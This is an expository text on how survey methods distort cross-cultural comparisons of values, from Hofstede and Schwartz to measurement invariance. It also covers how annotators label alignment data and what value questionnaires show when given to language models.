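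Ralston, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Are societal-level values still relevant measures in the twenty-first century businessworld?*, tested whether people in the same society share work values. They used questionnaires that 9,147 businesspeople in 39 societies had filled in between 2001 and 2011. A computer sorted the respondents into ten clusters with similar values, after adjusting for age and gender. If each society had a common set of work values, most of its members would have been in the same cluster. In 38 of the 39 societies, they were spread widely. Chile had the highest concentration among these, with 32 per cent of its respondents in one cluster, while the United States had no more than 15 per cent in any.

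Austria was the exception, with 85 per cent of its 104 respondents in a single cluster that contained nobody from any other country. Ralston and colleagues report that the value scales related to each other very differently in Austria than elsewhere, although its average scores were unremarkable. A problem with the Austrian data seems a more likely explanation than a uniquely uniform Austrian business culture.

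The spread within the other 38 societies is about what a small country share would produce. It is not evidence against an influential scheme that groups countries into 11 cultural clusters, though Ralston and colleagues also interpret it that way. The scheme groups country averages, which can fall into clear groups even when the people behind them overlap heavily. Their second result is more useful for predicting behaviour. Employees' own values helped considerably to predict how they behaved at work, and their society's values added much less.

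### Hofstede's dimensions in newer surveys

A country-level dimension can also fail to reappear in new country-level data. In *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture*, Minkov (2017) looked for Hofstede's dimensions in a survey of nearly 53,000 randomly selected people in 56 countries. Minkov had co-written a book with Hofstede, so he was not a hostile critic.

Individualism was well supported, though Minkov replaced the old scores with a better measure. Power distance looked like one aspect of individualism versus collectivism rather than a separate dimension. Uncertainty avoidance was not coherent, because approval of strict rules was associated with collectivism and unrelated to national anxiety. Masculinity versus femininity was not supported either. That dimension implies that countries which stress "masculine" goals put less weight on "feminine" ones, but countries that stressed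 one kind of goal tended to stress the other too. Long-term orientation became coherent only after Minkov redefined it and renamed it flexibility versus monumentalism.

Hofstede had asked about work, and Minkov's earlier questions may not have matched his closely enough to test his model fairly. *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach* (Minkov and Kaasa, 2020) therefore used questions about work goals and stress at work, answered by over 50,000 people in 47 countries. Uncertainty avoidance and masculinity versus femininity again failed to replicate, while the revised individualism replicated almost perfectly. The two failed dimensions probably reflect peculiarities of IBM's staff, as McSweeney's objection would suggest.

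The Culture Factor, which publishes Hofstede's scores, says in its *Frequently asked questions* that it updated the scores for individualism and long-term orientation in 2023 using the 56-country survey. Two datasets that both cite "Hofstede's individualism" may therefore contain different scores for the same country.

### The case for national culture

Schwartz does not think that a small country share counts against national culture. He regards culture as a latent construct that exists outside individuals and that researchers can only infer from its effects. These effects include laws, schools, proverbs, the expectations people meet every day, and people's values. On this view, an individual's answers are a weak indicator of the culture, and averaging many people's answers gives a better one.

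A survey can measure differences between countries' average values accurately even when a person's country predicts little about that person's values. If country accounts for 10 per cent of the variance in individual answers and a survey has 200 respondents per country, about 96 per cent of the variance among the country averages reflects true differences between countries. If country accounts for only 4.2 per cent, the figure is still about 90 per cent.

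Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On "Nationology"*, compare a nation to a gravitational field that draws its members towards a centre. They showed with World Values Survey data that individuals cluster around their nation's average. They also averaged answers within towns and regions and found that nations accounted for most of the variation among these averages.

That finding is compatible with country accounting for only a small share of the variance among individuals. Suppose country accounts for 10 per cent of that variance, town for 2 per cent, and personal differences for 88 per cent. Averaging 50 people per town shrinks the personal part from 88 to 1.8, so country accounts for about 73 per cent of the variance among town averages (10 parts out of 13.8). The result does show that towns in the same country differ much less than countries do.

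The evidence that people's values are pulled toward their national average is weaker. People would cluster around that average whatever caused their values, because most people are near the average in any bell-shaped distribution.

Akaliyski and colleagues also report that ethnic, linguistic, religious and demographic groups add very little to what nations already explain. Taras and colleagues instead suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions, social classes, and free or oppressed societies. They note that colonial powers drew many borders with little regard for the people living there, as when Britain merged two colonies to create Nigeria in 1914. But free and oppressed societies are groups of countries, so within one dataset that grouping can't account for more variance than the individual countries do. Hanel and colleagues also found that countries differed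 more than income groups or the sexes, so country seems to be the best single grouping available.

Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, argue that dimensions describing individuals and dimensions describing countries need different tests. A psychologist's dimension should correspond to something in people's minds. A country-level dimension is a set of related national characteristics that researchers group together because the set explains differences between societies, and those characteristics need not go together among individuals. This is a reasonable answer to Brewer and Venaik about the dimensions themselves, but it doesn't justify uncertainty avoidance or masculinity, which failed as descriptions of countries.

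### Describing a country by its mix of people

Witte and colleagues accept that cultures have values but reject the average as a way to measure them. Psychologists normally average a person's answers to several questions only after checking that the answers correlate. Averaging answers across people requires a similar check, and Schwartz's circle implies that the check will often fail, because people at opposite points of the circle have opposite priorities.

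Their alternative starts with ten ideal types, one for each value. The theory predicts each type's full ranking of the values from the distances around the circle. For example, a stimulation type ranks stimulation first, then hedonism and self-direction, and puts security, conformity and tradition last. The researchers correlate each respondent's ranking with all ten predicted rankings and assign the person to a type only if the correlation is at least 0.5. They then describe a country by how common each type is.

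A country's average rankings can hide strong priorities held by everyone in it. Based on the predicted rankings, if half of a country's people were stimulation types and half were conformity types, the average rank of every value would be between 5 and 6.25 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the country would appear to have almost no priorities.

Witte and colleagues applied the method to two rounds of the European Social Survey and, based on the results, replaced Schwartz's three cultural contrasts with two: alteration versus preservation, and amenability versus dominance. Sorting people into types doesn't capture how strongly they hold their priorities, and it leaves out anyone who fits no type well. It also can't reliably separate conformity from tradition, since the two predicted rankings differ only in which of those values comes first and correlate at 0.99.

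The counts are still useful for choosing labellers. A team recruiting ten people in the divided country would choose five of each type if it matched the counts, but could choose ten people with no strong priorities if it matched only the national average.

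## How questionnaires distort comparisons across cultures

A survey can measure a country's average answer precisely and still misrepresent what its people value. For example, if people in one country tend to pick higher numbers on any rating scale, interviewing more of them won't correct the inflated average. Cross-cultural psychologists usually divide such errors into three kinds, following Fons van de Vijver and his collaborators. Construct bias means that a value covers different things in different cultures, or that the questionnaire leaves it out. Method bias comes from whom researchers recruit, how they carry out the survey, or how respondents use the rating scale. Item bias affects a single question, often because of its translation.

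People who label training data also answer fixed questions on fixed scales, so they can introduce the same errors.

### Construct bias

Most well-known value questionnaires started from lists that American, European or Israeli researchers drew up. In the 1980s Michael Harris Bond instead asked Chinese social scientists which values were fundamental to Chinese people. He turned their suggestions into the 40 items of the Chinese Value Survey, which include filial piety, thrift and having a sense of shame. Students in 22 countries then rated the items.

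The country averages formed four dimensions. Three were related to Hofstede's, but the fourth, which Bond's team called Confucian work dynamism, had no counterpart in the IBM data. It set persistence and thrift against goals such as saving face and respecting tradition. IBM's questions hadn't covered these values, so no analysis of the answers could have revealed the dimension. Hofstede later added it to his model as long-term orientation. None of the Chinese survey's dimensions matched uncertainty avoidance, which could be a gap in that survey or an early sign of the incoherence Minkov later found.

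A dictionary is a less selective starting point than a list of experts' suggestions. Researchers collect the words that can name a guiding principle and ask speakers to rate how important each one is to them. Toivo Aavik and Jüri Allik did this in Estonian and found six groups of values, several of them close to Schwartz's. The method misses values that speakers express in phrases or proverbs, and researchers still have to decide which words in two languages correspond. If a value taxonomy for training data doesn't include filial piety, labellers have to put the family shop request under conformity, tradition or benevolence, or leave it untagged.

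Even a value that appears on every list can bring different acts to mind in different countries. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) point out in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* that Turkish people value equality as much as other Europeans do but support gender equality less. In most European countries, people who value equality in general also tend to favour gender equality, but in Turkey the relationship is slightly negative.

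Hanel and colleagues looked for more differences of this sort among 630 people, mostly students, in north-east Brazil, south-west India and Wales. Each participant received four values from a set of 23 and described typical situations in which each value mattered. For protecting the environment, 62 per cent of the Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3 per cent of the Indians. For creativity, 57 per cent of the British participants mentioned art, compared with 6 per cent of the Indians. Brazilians often described wealth as a good family life, and social power as social responsibility.

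Gaps this large were rare, mainly because people in the same country gave varied examples. For 12 of the 23 values, no example came from even half the participants in any country. The comparison with India is also weak because the Indian students wrote in English and the researchers struggled to interpret some of their answers. A missing example may reflect the students' English rather than their idea of the value.

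A second study reversed the task by showing examples to 427 Brazilian and 250 British students and asking them which of six options each one served best. Both groups judged 137 of the examples, and for 86 of these, both chose the intended value clearly more often than any other option. The 86 included examples that people had tended to come up with in only one of the countries. The groups differed by 50 percentage points or more on only five examples. One was travelling, which 84 per cent of the Brazilians linked to pleasure and 75 per cent of the British linked to freedom. People in the two countries therefore seem to recognise mostly the same acts as expressions of a value, even if different acts occur to them first.

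The widest split was over living your own life and not following the crowd. Among the British students, 83 per cent matched this to freedom, while 84 per cent of the Brazilians matched it to self-discipline. Schwartz places freedom under self-direction and self-discipline under conformity, so labellers from the two countries could give opposite tags to an answer advising the user to leave the shop and go to university.

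### Method bias: response styles

Some people agree with almost any statement, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. The Portrait Values Questionnaire is vulnerable to it because every portrait describes someone who holds a value. A respondent who readily says "like me" will score high on both tradition and stimulation.

Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, analysed 98 national samples from the European Social Survey. They divided the variance in people's answers into two axes of the value circle and a general tendency to give high or low ratings. This tendency accounted for 12 per cent of the variance in Belgium in 2006 and 32 per cent in Turkey in 2008. It was stronger in less developed countries, with a correlation of −0.66 between its size and an index of development. Some of it may reflect what people actually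 value, however, because a person who cares deeply about many things gives the same high ratings as a person who agrees with everything.

Their results also cast some doubt on the value circle in poorer countries. One of its two axes contrasts growth values, such as self-direction and universalism, with protection values, such as security and power. This axis accounted for 22 per cent of the variance in Austria in 2002 but only 2 per cent in Turkey in 2008. People in poorer countries may experience less conflict between growth and protection. Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing, could instead be hiding a real conflict, because samples with more acquiescence had less variance on this axis. But it should then also have hidden the other axis, which contrasts personal with social values, and it did not.

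A labeller who rates nearly every answer as respectful has the same habit, which a team could mistake for a high opinion of the model.

Some people favour the ends of a scale, and others favour its middle. This can shift an average even when opinions are identical. Suppose that in two countries 70 per cent of people lean towards agreeing with a statement and 30 per cent towards disagreeing. In one country, everyone uses the ends of a six-point scale, so the average is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5. In the other, everyone stays near the middle, and the average is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.7.

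Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, raise the possibility that a reported link between people's experiences of love and how modern their country is could come partly from differences in how people use the response scale. *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles* adds that many researchers who check whether a questionnaire works equally well in different groups overlook these differences altogether. Two labellers can likewise use a scale differently while agreeing about which of two answers is better, as when one scores them 5 and 1 and the other 4 and 3.

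Respondents may also describe themselves as they would like to be seen, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Replication Index's *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020) found that halo bias, a tendency to rate oneself favourably on everything, strongly affected the American answers. With this bias corrected, Japanese respondents scored higher than Americans on conscientiousness, extraversion and openness to experience, and lower on neuroticism and agreeableness.

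The undistorted answer is harder to identify for values. Vauclair, Fischer and colleagues (2015), in *What Kinds of Value Motives Guide People in Their Moral Attitudes?*, point out that an importance rating mixes what people enjoy with what their society has taught them to value, a distinction close to Hofstede's between the desired and the desirable. A correction that removed everything people had learned to approve of would also remove a good part of their values. Similarly, labellers who know that a researcher will read their choices may mark the more considerate-sounding answer as better even if they would rather have received the other one.

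### Centering

If a habit raises all of a person's ratings by the same amount, subtracting the person's average from each rating removes the effect. For example, a respondent who rates tradition 5 on a six-point scale and averages 5.2 across all the items has a centred score of −0.2 for tradition. A second respondent rates tradition only 4 but averages 3.5, so his centred score is +0.5. Centring makes him the more traditional of the two, although her raw rating is higher.

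The right order depends on the research question. GESIS recommends centred scores for comparing people's or countries' priorities and for relating values to attitudes, on the grounds that attitudes and behaviour depend on how important a value is relative to the person's other values. When tradition conflicts with something else the woman cares about, she will usually put the other first. Raw scores suit studies of how values relate to one another and regressions that include several values at once, because those analyses already allow for differences in scale use.

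One objection to centering is that it treats every difference in people's averages as a rating habit. If the woman in the example really cares more than the man about nearly everything, including tradition, her higher rating was accurate and centering erased a real difference.

Centering also creates negative correlations. A person's centred scores add up to zero, so a high score on one value has to be balanced by lower scores elsewhere. If k values all vary equally, the average correlation between their centred scores must be

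−1 / (k − 1)

Centring each person's scores on their own mean makes the average correlation between values negative, whatever people believe. The average is −1 for two values, about −0.11 for Schwartz's ten, and −0.05 for the 21 separate portraits. Strack and Dobewall object to earlier studies of the conflict between growth and protection values because those studies used centred items and would have found some conflict anyway. The effect is small with many items, but it is always in the direction that Schwartz's theory predicts for opposing values.

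The result also depends on the other items in the questionnaire. If the researchers added several items about pleasure and the woman rated them low, her average might fall from 5.2 to 4.8. Her score for tradition would then rise from −0.2 to +0.2, although her view of tradition had not changed.

Finally, centering corrects only for a person's average answer, not for how widely their answers spread. A person who answers 6 and 1 and a person who answers 4 and 3 both average 3.5, but the first person's centered scores are 2.5 points from zero and the second person's are 0.5. Dividing each person's scores by their spread would make the scores equal, but it would also erase any real difference in how strongly the two people feel.

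Subtracting each labeller's average score carries a similar risk, because a labeller who happened to receive worse answers will wrongly appear strict.

### Ranking compared with rating

Ranking avoids these habits. Everyone who ranks 18 values uses each position from 1 to 18 once, so nobody can agree with everything or keep to the middle. But ranks do not show how strongly a person holds each value, so someone who cares passionately about all 18 can produce the same list as someone who is indifferent to them all. Ranks also add up to a fixed total, which creates the same artificial negative correlations as centering.

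Alignment data allows a direct comparison of the two formats. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked annotators to rate two answers separately on five-point scales, then say which they preferred and by how much. Annotators could reject both answers as invalid, but they could not declare a tie. The difference between the two helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the preference, so the formats mostly agreed. But when the two helpfulness ratings were equal, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 per cent of cases.

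Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparison picks up finer differences than rating. That is probably mostly true, since several annotators judged each pair independently and their preferences agreed. But a forced choice can also reflect things unrelated to quality. The annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6 per cent of tasks and the first in 36.5 per cent. This may be an order effect, although the second answers may also have come from stronger models more often. In *GYROval*, a forced-choice test of cultural values for language models, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite a warning from survey research that forced choice may simply replace one response effect with another.

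Preference pairs remove the effect of leniency, because a labeller who would score both answers a point too high still makes the same choice between them. But disagreement between labellers needs more care when the data concern values. Wang and colleagues dropped about 10 per cent of their tasks because the labellers disagreed too much, then 22 per cent of the rest because the average preference was close to zero. This filtering mainly removes noise from data about helpfulness, but in data about family duty or religion it would remove many of the requests on which people hold different values.

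### Method bias: the reference-group effect

Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) argue in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* that ratings of values and traits are hard to compare across cultures because people judge themselves against those around them. They call this the reference-group effect. Likert scales are rating scales with steps such as "agree" and "strongly agree". The same problem arises when people rate their own height. A man who is 175 cm tall will feel fairly tall in a country where the average man is 173 cm, while a man who is 180 cm tall will feel short where the average is 183 cm. If both rate their height from "very short" to "very tall", the shorter man may well give the higher rating.

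Scholars in many disciplines describe East Asians as more collectivist than North Americans, but questionnaires generally don't show this difference, as Oyserman and Uskul also found for Japan. Heine and colleagues found 76 published comparisons, of which 42 went in the expected direction and 34 in the opposite one, about what chance would produce. They then showed a standard questionnaire on independence and interdependence (seeing oneself as separate from others or as bound up with them) to 14 professors who specialised in Japan and were not psychologists. For each of the 23 items, most of the professors thought that Japanese and North Americans differed in the expected way.

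The next study varied whom participants compared themselves with. The participants, 27 Canadians of European descent who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada, all knew both countries. With the ordinary wording, the expected difference between the groups accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance. When participants compared themselves with people from the other country, on items beginning with a phrase such as "Compared to most Japanese", it accounted for 31 per cent. When they compared themselves with their own compatriots, the difference reversed, and the Canadians described themselves as more interdependent than the Japanese did.

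Asking people to compare themselves with "most Japanese" could simply bring out their stereotypes. Heine and colleagues therefore reanalysed questionnaires that mentioned no comparison group, completed by 1,280 students and recent graduates in Canada and 551 students in Japan. Within Canada, people of European descent scored higher on independence and lower on interdependence than people of Asian descent. Within Japan, students who had lived in a Western country also scored higher on independence and lower on interdependence than those who had not. But the Canadian sample scored higher than the Japanese sample on both scales.

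Acquiescence could make Canadians score higher on both scales, but subtracting one score from the other would largely cancel this effect, and the expected difference still did not appear. A difference that appears within each country but not in comparisons between countries is fairly good evidence for the reference-group effect.

Studies of other traits reach different conclusions. *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* found that behavioural and demographic signs of conscientiousness matched what people believed about national character but did not match countries' average self-ratings. *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* examined how people rate their own social and economic position. If respondents compared themselves only with their compatriots, people in rich countries should not rate themselves higher than people in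 poor ones, but in two large international surveys they clearly did.

That result shows that the effect is not universal, but it may not carry over to values. People everywhere see foreign wealth on television and have a rough idea of what "upper class" means, but they have no similar shared standard for what it means to respect tradition "very much". The effect is probably strongest for qualities that people can judge only by comparison with those around them.

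Differing standards distort comparisons of averages between groups, but not comparisons of people who share a standard. Centering each person's ratings on their own average doesn't help, because the shift differs from one value to the next. Asking about concrete situations may help more. In earlier research by Kaiping Peng and colleagues, summarised by Heine and colleagues, Chinese and American respondents' value ratings bore almost no relation to what experts on the two cultures had predicted, whereas their answers to concrete scenarios fit the predictions. Peng's team also suggested that some odd ratings arise because people value what they lack. For example, Singaporean Chinese gave more weight than Americans to choosing their own goals, and Americans gave more weight than Chinese respondents to humility.

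Choosing between two answers to the family shop request is more like responding to a scenario than giving a rating. But a labeller scoring an answer for respectfulness will judge it by what counts as respectful where they live.

### Method bias: who takes part

Students are easy to recruit, but those in different countries may not be similar enough to compare. In the study of moral attitudes by Vauclair and colleagues, the average age was 27 in Brazil and 20 in the Philippines, and women made up 57 per cent of the Turkish sample but 80 per cent of the Finnish one. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for education, because everyone was at university. Turkish and British students had almost the same average scores for attitudes to personal and sexual issues, at 2.39 and 2.42, while Filipino students averaged 3.83. Representative samples of Turkey and Britain would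 probably have differed much more.

Online panels reach older people and people with jobs, but only those with internet access, who are more likely to live in cities. In *On being better than average in values*, Chinese panel members ranked conformity lower and self-direction higher than the researchers expected in a collectivist country. The panel may have been unrepresentative, or the expectation may have been wrong, and the study's results cannot show which explanation is correct.

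Annotation platforms are online panels further limited to people who want this kind of work at the pay offered.

### Item bias

A questionnaire can measure a value well overall but include one question that works differently in one country, so that people who hold the value equally strongly answer it differently. Researchers usually suspect the translation. National teams translated the European Social Survey's portraits from English into more than two dozen languages, and GESIS reproduces the notes that explain the wording. One portrait describes a person who wants to get respect from others, and its note says this means getting respect, not deserving it. The item is supposed to measure how much people value power. If a translator wrote "deserve", people who want to be honourable but don't want to control anyone would agree with it, and their country would appear to value power more than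 it does.

According to another note, "secure" surroundings are actually safe, rather than just feeling safe to the person living there. Many languages have separate words for the two meanings.

Item bias could also explain part of the disagreement between Brazilian and British students about not following the crowd. If the Portuguese term for self-discipline that the Brazilians saw suggests governing oneself rather than controlling one's impulses, the 84 per cent who chose it meant something close to what the British students meant by freedom. That part of the disagreement would then come from the wording of one term rather than a difference in values. Translating "respectful" or "harmless" in labelling instructions for annotators in several countries carries the same risk.

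### Three levels of measurement invariance

Researchers can test for some of these problems statistically. The standard method assumes that each answer depends on an underlying value that nobody can observe directly:

y = τ + λ·η + ε

Here y is a person's answer to one question, and η is how strongly they hold the value. The loading λ is how much the answer rises when η rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the expected answer of someone whose η is zero, and ε is whatever else affected the answer. Measurement invariance means that these relationships are the same in every group. Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before.

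| Level | What has to be the same in every country | Which comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which value | Whether the same value dimensions exist |
| Metric | Also the loadings λ | How strongly the value relates to other things, such as attitudes |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts τ | Countries' average scores |

Suppose that λ is 1 in two countries, but τ is 1.0 in the first and 1.5 in the second because of a translation. Two people with the same underlying value of 3 will answer 4.0 and 4.5. Metric invariance holds, so a researcher can compare how well tradition predicts attitudes in each country, but scalar invariance fails and the second country's average is half a point too high. If λ were also 0.5 in the second country, differences in how much people there valued tradition would look half as large as they should, and comparing how well tradition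 predicts attitudes would give wrong results too.

Ranking countries requires scalar invariance, which Meitinger, Davidov and colleagues (2020) note is particularly hard to establish. Some researchers therefore settle for partial invariance, in which at least two questions per value work the same way everywhere. Others test for approximate invariance, which allows many small differences, for example by assuming that 95 per cent of them lie within about 0.2 of zero. Jan Cieciuch and colleagues found approximate invariance across countries for Schwartz's 19 refined values.

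The same distinction applies when two groups of labellers score answers for respectfulness. A team needs scalar invariance to say which group found the answers more respectful on average, but only metric invariance to say which group gives respectfulness more weight when choosing an answer.

### The dispute over emancipative values

Political scientists have argued at length about what to conclude when a test fails. Their main example is Welzel's index of emancipative values, which combines 12 questions from the World Values Survey. It has four parts: autonomy (which qualities children should learn), equality between women and men, choice (whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality can be justified) and voice (whether people should have a say). Researchers often use the index to explain why some countries are more democratic than others.

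Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, tested the index across the ten cultural zones into which Welzel groups countries. It failed at the configural level, the weakest of the three levels, because the 12 questions did not fit the intended structure well in any zone. Sokolov could get a solution only after dropping the question about protecting freedom of speech in five zones and, in three, the question about whether men should have priority when jobs are scarce. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, describes a similar attempt with a colleague on a related index, which produced no solution.

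Only the choice questions were consistently related to one another everywhere. Sokolov tested them further using a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect and a drop of more than 0.01 is a warning sign. Requiring equal loadings lowered the fit from 1.000 to 0.911, and requiring equal intercepts as well lowered it to 0.557. The starting figure means little, because three questions always fit a single dimension perfectly. However, the choice questions passed the approximate test across the ten zones and, in most rounds of the survey, across countries.

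The countries that fitted worst were all Muslim, including Algeria, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. In most of them, acceptance of homosexuality had little to do with acceptance of abortion and divorce. Sokolov suggests this is because religious law treats homosexual acts as a crime but permits abortion and divorce in some circumstances. If so, people understood the question, and the failed test reflects a real difference in how their attitudes fit together. The practical effect was also limited. Countries' raw averages on the choice questions correlated with the averages from the approximate model at more than 0.9 in three of four rounds and at 0.82 in the other.

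Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) reply in *Non-Invariance?* that such failures are largely a mathematical effect of using scales with fixed end points. When a country's average is close to one end, its answers have little room to vary, and answers that barely vary can't correlate strongly.

For example, suppose a survey asks yes-or-no questions about homosexuality and abortion, and in every country everyone who accepts homosexuality also accepts abortion. If 50 per cent of people in one country accept homosexuality and 60 per cent accept abortion, the correlation between the two answers is 0.82. If only 2 per cent accept homosexuality and 20 per cent accept abortion in a second country, it is 0.29. The two attitudes are connected in the same way in both countries, but the loading in a test would be much lower in the second. Welzel and colleagues conclude that a failed test doesn't prove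 that people understood the questions differently. They prefer to judge an index by whether it has the relationships that theory predicts with other things, such as democracy.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) make three objections in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. The first is that Welzel and colleagues treat the index as a sum of components that need not correlate, but give too little reason for this view and ignore how hard it makes the index to check. Researchers who use invariance tests assume instead that an underlying value causes the answers, so the answers should correlate. The second objection is that some versions of factor analysis are designed for answers in a few ordered categories, and these can recover a strong connection even when the averages are close to the end of the scale. The third is that researchers who relate an index to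 democracy across countries already assume that its scores are comparable.

The third objection seems the strongest. If people in democracies feel freer to admit unpopular opinions to an interviewer, the index will rise with democracy even where private opinions are the same. The correlation used to defend the index will then come partly from this bias. Sokolov used a simulation to show how errors shared by a whole country can add to such correlations.

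The arithmetic argument also can't explain the few negative loadings Sokolov found, because crowding at the end of a scale can shrink a correlation towards zero but can't turn a positive one negative. These loadings don't settle the matter, because the autonomy and voice questions make people choose some goals over others, which produces negative correlations for the same reason that ranking does. Welzel and colleagues repeated their case in *Against the Mainstream*, with a mathematical proof.

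Both sides have a point. A failed test can't prove that people misunderstood the questions, because it doesn't show why it failed. But a possible harmless reason for the failure does not make the averages comparable.

Measures of agreement between labellers have the same weakness as correlations near the end of a scale. Suppose two people label the same 100 answers and each marks three as disrespectful, but only one of those answers is the same. They agree on 96 of the 100, yet Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.31. A team that saw only the kappa might conclude that the two have different ideas of respect, but there are too few disrespectful answers to tell whether they do.

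## What happens when value questionnaires are given to language models

Teams that train a model on value-labelled data often give it a human questionnaire, such as Schwartz's portraits or GLOBE's questions, to find out whether the data changed the values it expresses. Suppose the data consisted of requests like the one about the family shop, with the family's side marked as preferred, and the model's average rating for the tradition portraits rose from 3.4 to 4.1. Training may have made the model more favourable to tradition, or it may only have made the model more likely to pick high numbers. In the second case, its score for stimulation would have risen too.

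### Separating a trait from a habit

A questionnaire can separate these two explanations if some of its items are reversed. "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" both measure neuroticism, but an anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. Someone who agrees with almost anything agrees with both.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this idea to 56 language models. They describe each answer with the equation

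x = m + k·(θ − m) + b + ε

A respondent's answer x can be modelled as x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε, where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's true position on the trait, and k is +1 for an ordinary (forward) item and −1 for a reversed one. The response bias b is the respondent's tendency to answer high or low whatever the item says, and ε is random error. Over many items the errors largely cancel, so the average answer is about θ + b on forward items and 2m − θ + b on reversed ones. Adding the midpoint to half the difference between these averages (forward minus reversed) estimates the trait, and subtracting the midpoint from half their sum estimates the bias.

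Take a model that averages 4.2 on the forward items and 3.8 on the reversed items of a five-point scale with midpoint 3. Then

trait = 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2

bias = (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = +1.0

The model is almost neutral on the trait but answers a full point too high. A questionnaire with only forward items would have scored it at 4.2, and one with only reversed items at 2.2, after its scale was flipped so that high numbers meant more of the trait. A researcher could make the same model look high or low on the trait by using only forward or only reversed items.

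The same equation shows whether respondents differ mainly in the trait or in bias. The covariance between their forward and reverse averages equals the variance of the bias b minus the variance of the trait θ. The two averages are therefore negatively correlated when respondents differ mainly in the trait and positively correlated when they differ mainly in bias. If the correlation is ρ, bias accounts for a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance between respondents.

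Meyer and colleagues gave language models a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had also answered. Across its five traits, the correlation between answers to items worded for a trait and answers to items worded against it ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models. Bias towards answering the same way regardless of content therefore accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people, but 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models. Five of the models gave the same answer to every item, but the correlations were still at least +0.55 without them.

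These percentages describe differences between models, not how much of any one answer is bias. They are high partly because the models barely differed on the traits themselves. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less biased than the 46 open ones. The proprietary models' typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased.

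Meyer and colleagues also gave the models 24 measures of risk-taking, including questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. This brought the total to 29 instruments, in which between none and half of the items were reversed. The fewer reversed items an instrument had, the more consistent the models' answers looked. The correlation between the share of reversed items and the average correlation among items was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. With few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.85 to 0.96 for models, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a good scale. On balanced instruments, consistency fell to about zero. A high alpha from a questionnaire without reversed items is therefore no evidence that a model has the trait.

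Acquiescence pushes people's answers towards agreement, but some models were biased towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so no single correction would work for all of them. Meyer and colleagues do not know what causes this bias.

### How far the result applies to values

Meyer and colleagues studied only personality and risk-taking. The bias was about 1.7 times as large on the risk measures as on the personality questionnaire, so its size on a value questionnaire is hard to guess.

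A model's raw score for each value, such as tradition, is its true position plus b, its tendency to agree with an item regardless of content. Schwartz's portraits include no reversed items, so nobody can calculate b from the answers.

Centering should remove much of this error, and all of it if b is the same for every portrait. In the opening example, suppose the average across all portraits rose from 3.5 to 4.2 while tradition rose from 3.4 to 4.1. The centered score for tradition would be −0.1 both before and after training, so the apparent change would be only a change in b. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was fairly stable within one questionnaire, which supports this correction. But centering has the same drawbacks as it does with people, including that it hides any real rise in how much the model values everything.

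A team could instead write reversed portraits, such as one of a person who sees no point in keeping old customs. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale for half the items, which would take less work, but nobody has tested this yet. Reversing the scale for every item did not help.

### Changes in how the question is asked

Models also react to the layout of a question, so balanced items would not solve every problem. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). A team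 that changed the layout between two tests could mistake the effect for a change of culture.

Khan and colleagues also asked the models to rate job application letters rewritten to express opposite ends of Hofstede's dimensions, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed their preferences on three of the six dimensions.

Leaving out a neutral option can create a preference where there was none. An earlier study concluded from forced choices that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences between countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The forced choices may still matter if someone uses the model for decisions that allow no ties, but they are weak evidence of a strong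 preference.

In another experiment, Khan and colleagues tested whether a few cultural dimensions predict the rest. They had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as if living in each of 65 countries, then grouped countries with similar scores. Groups based on one or two dimensions matched those based on all six barely better than chance. The same was true of the real country scores, so the mismatch comes from Hofstede's dimensions, not from a defect in the models. A team that finds its model close to Japan on individualism has therefore learned little about whether it is close to Japan on long-term orientation.

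Khan and colleagues then asked the models to answer the opinion questions as someone from a particular country. On average, a model's answers were 6.14 times as far from a country's answers as two countries' answers were from each other. After an automatic search for a better prompt, the ratio fell to 1.94. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a culture than a prompted model.

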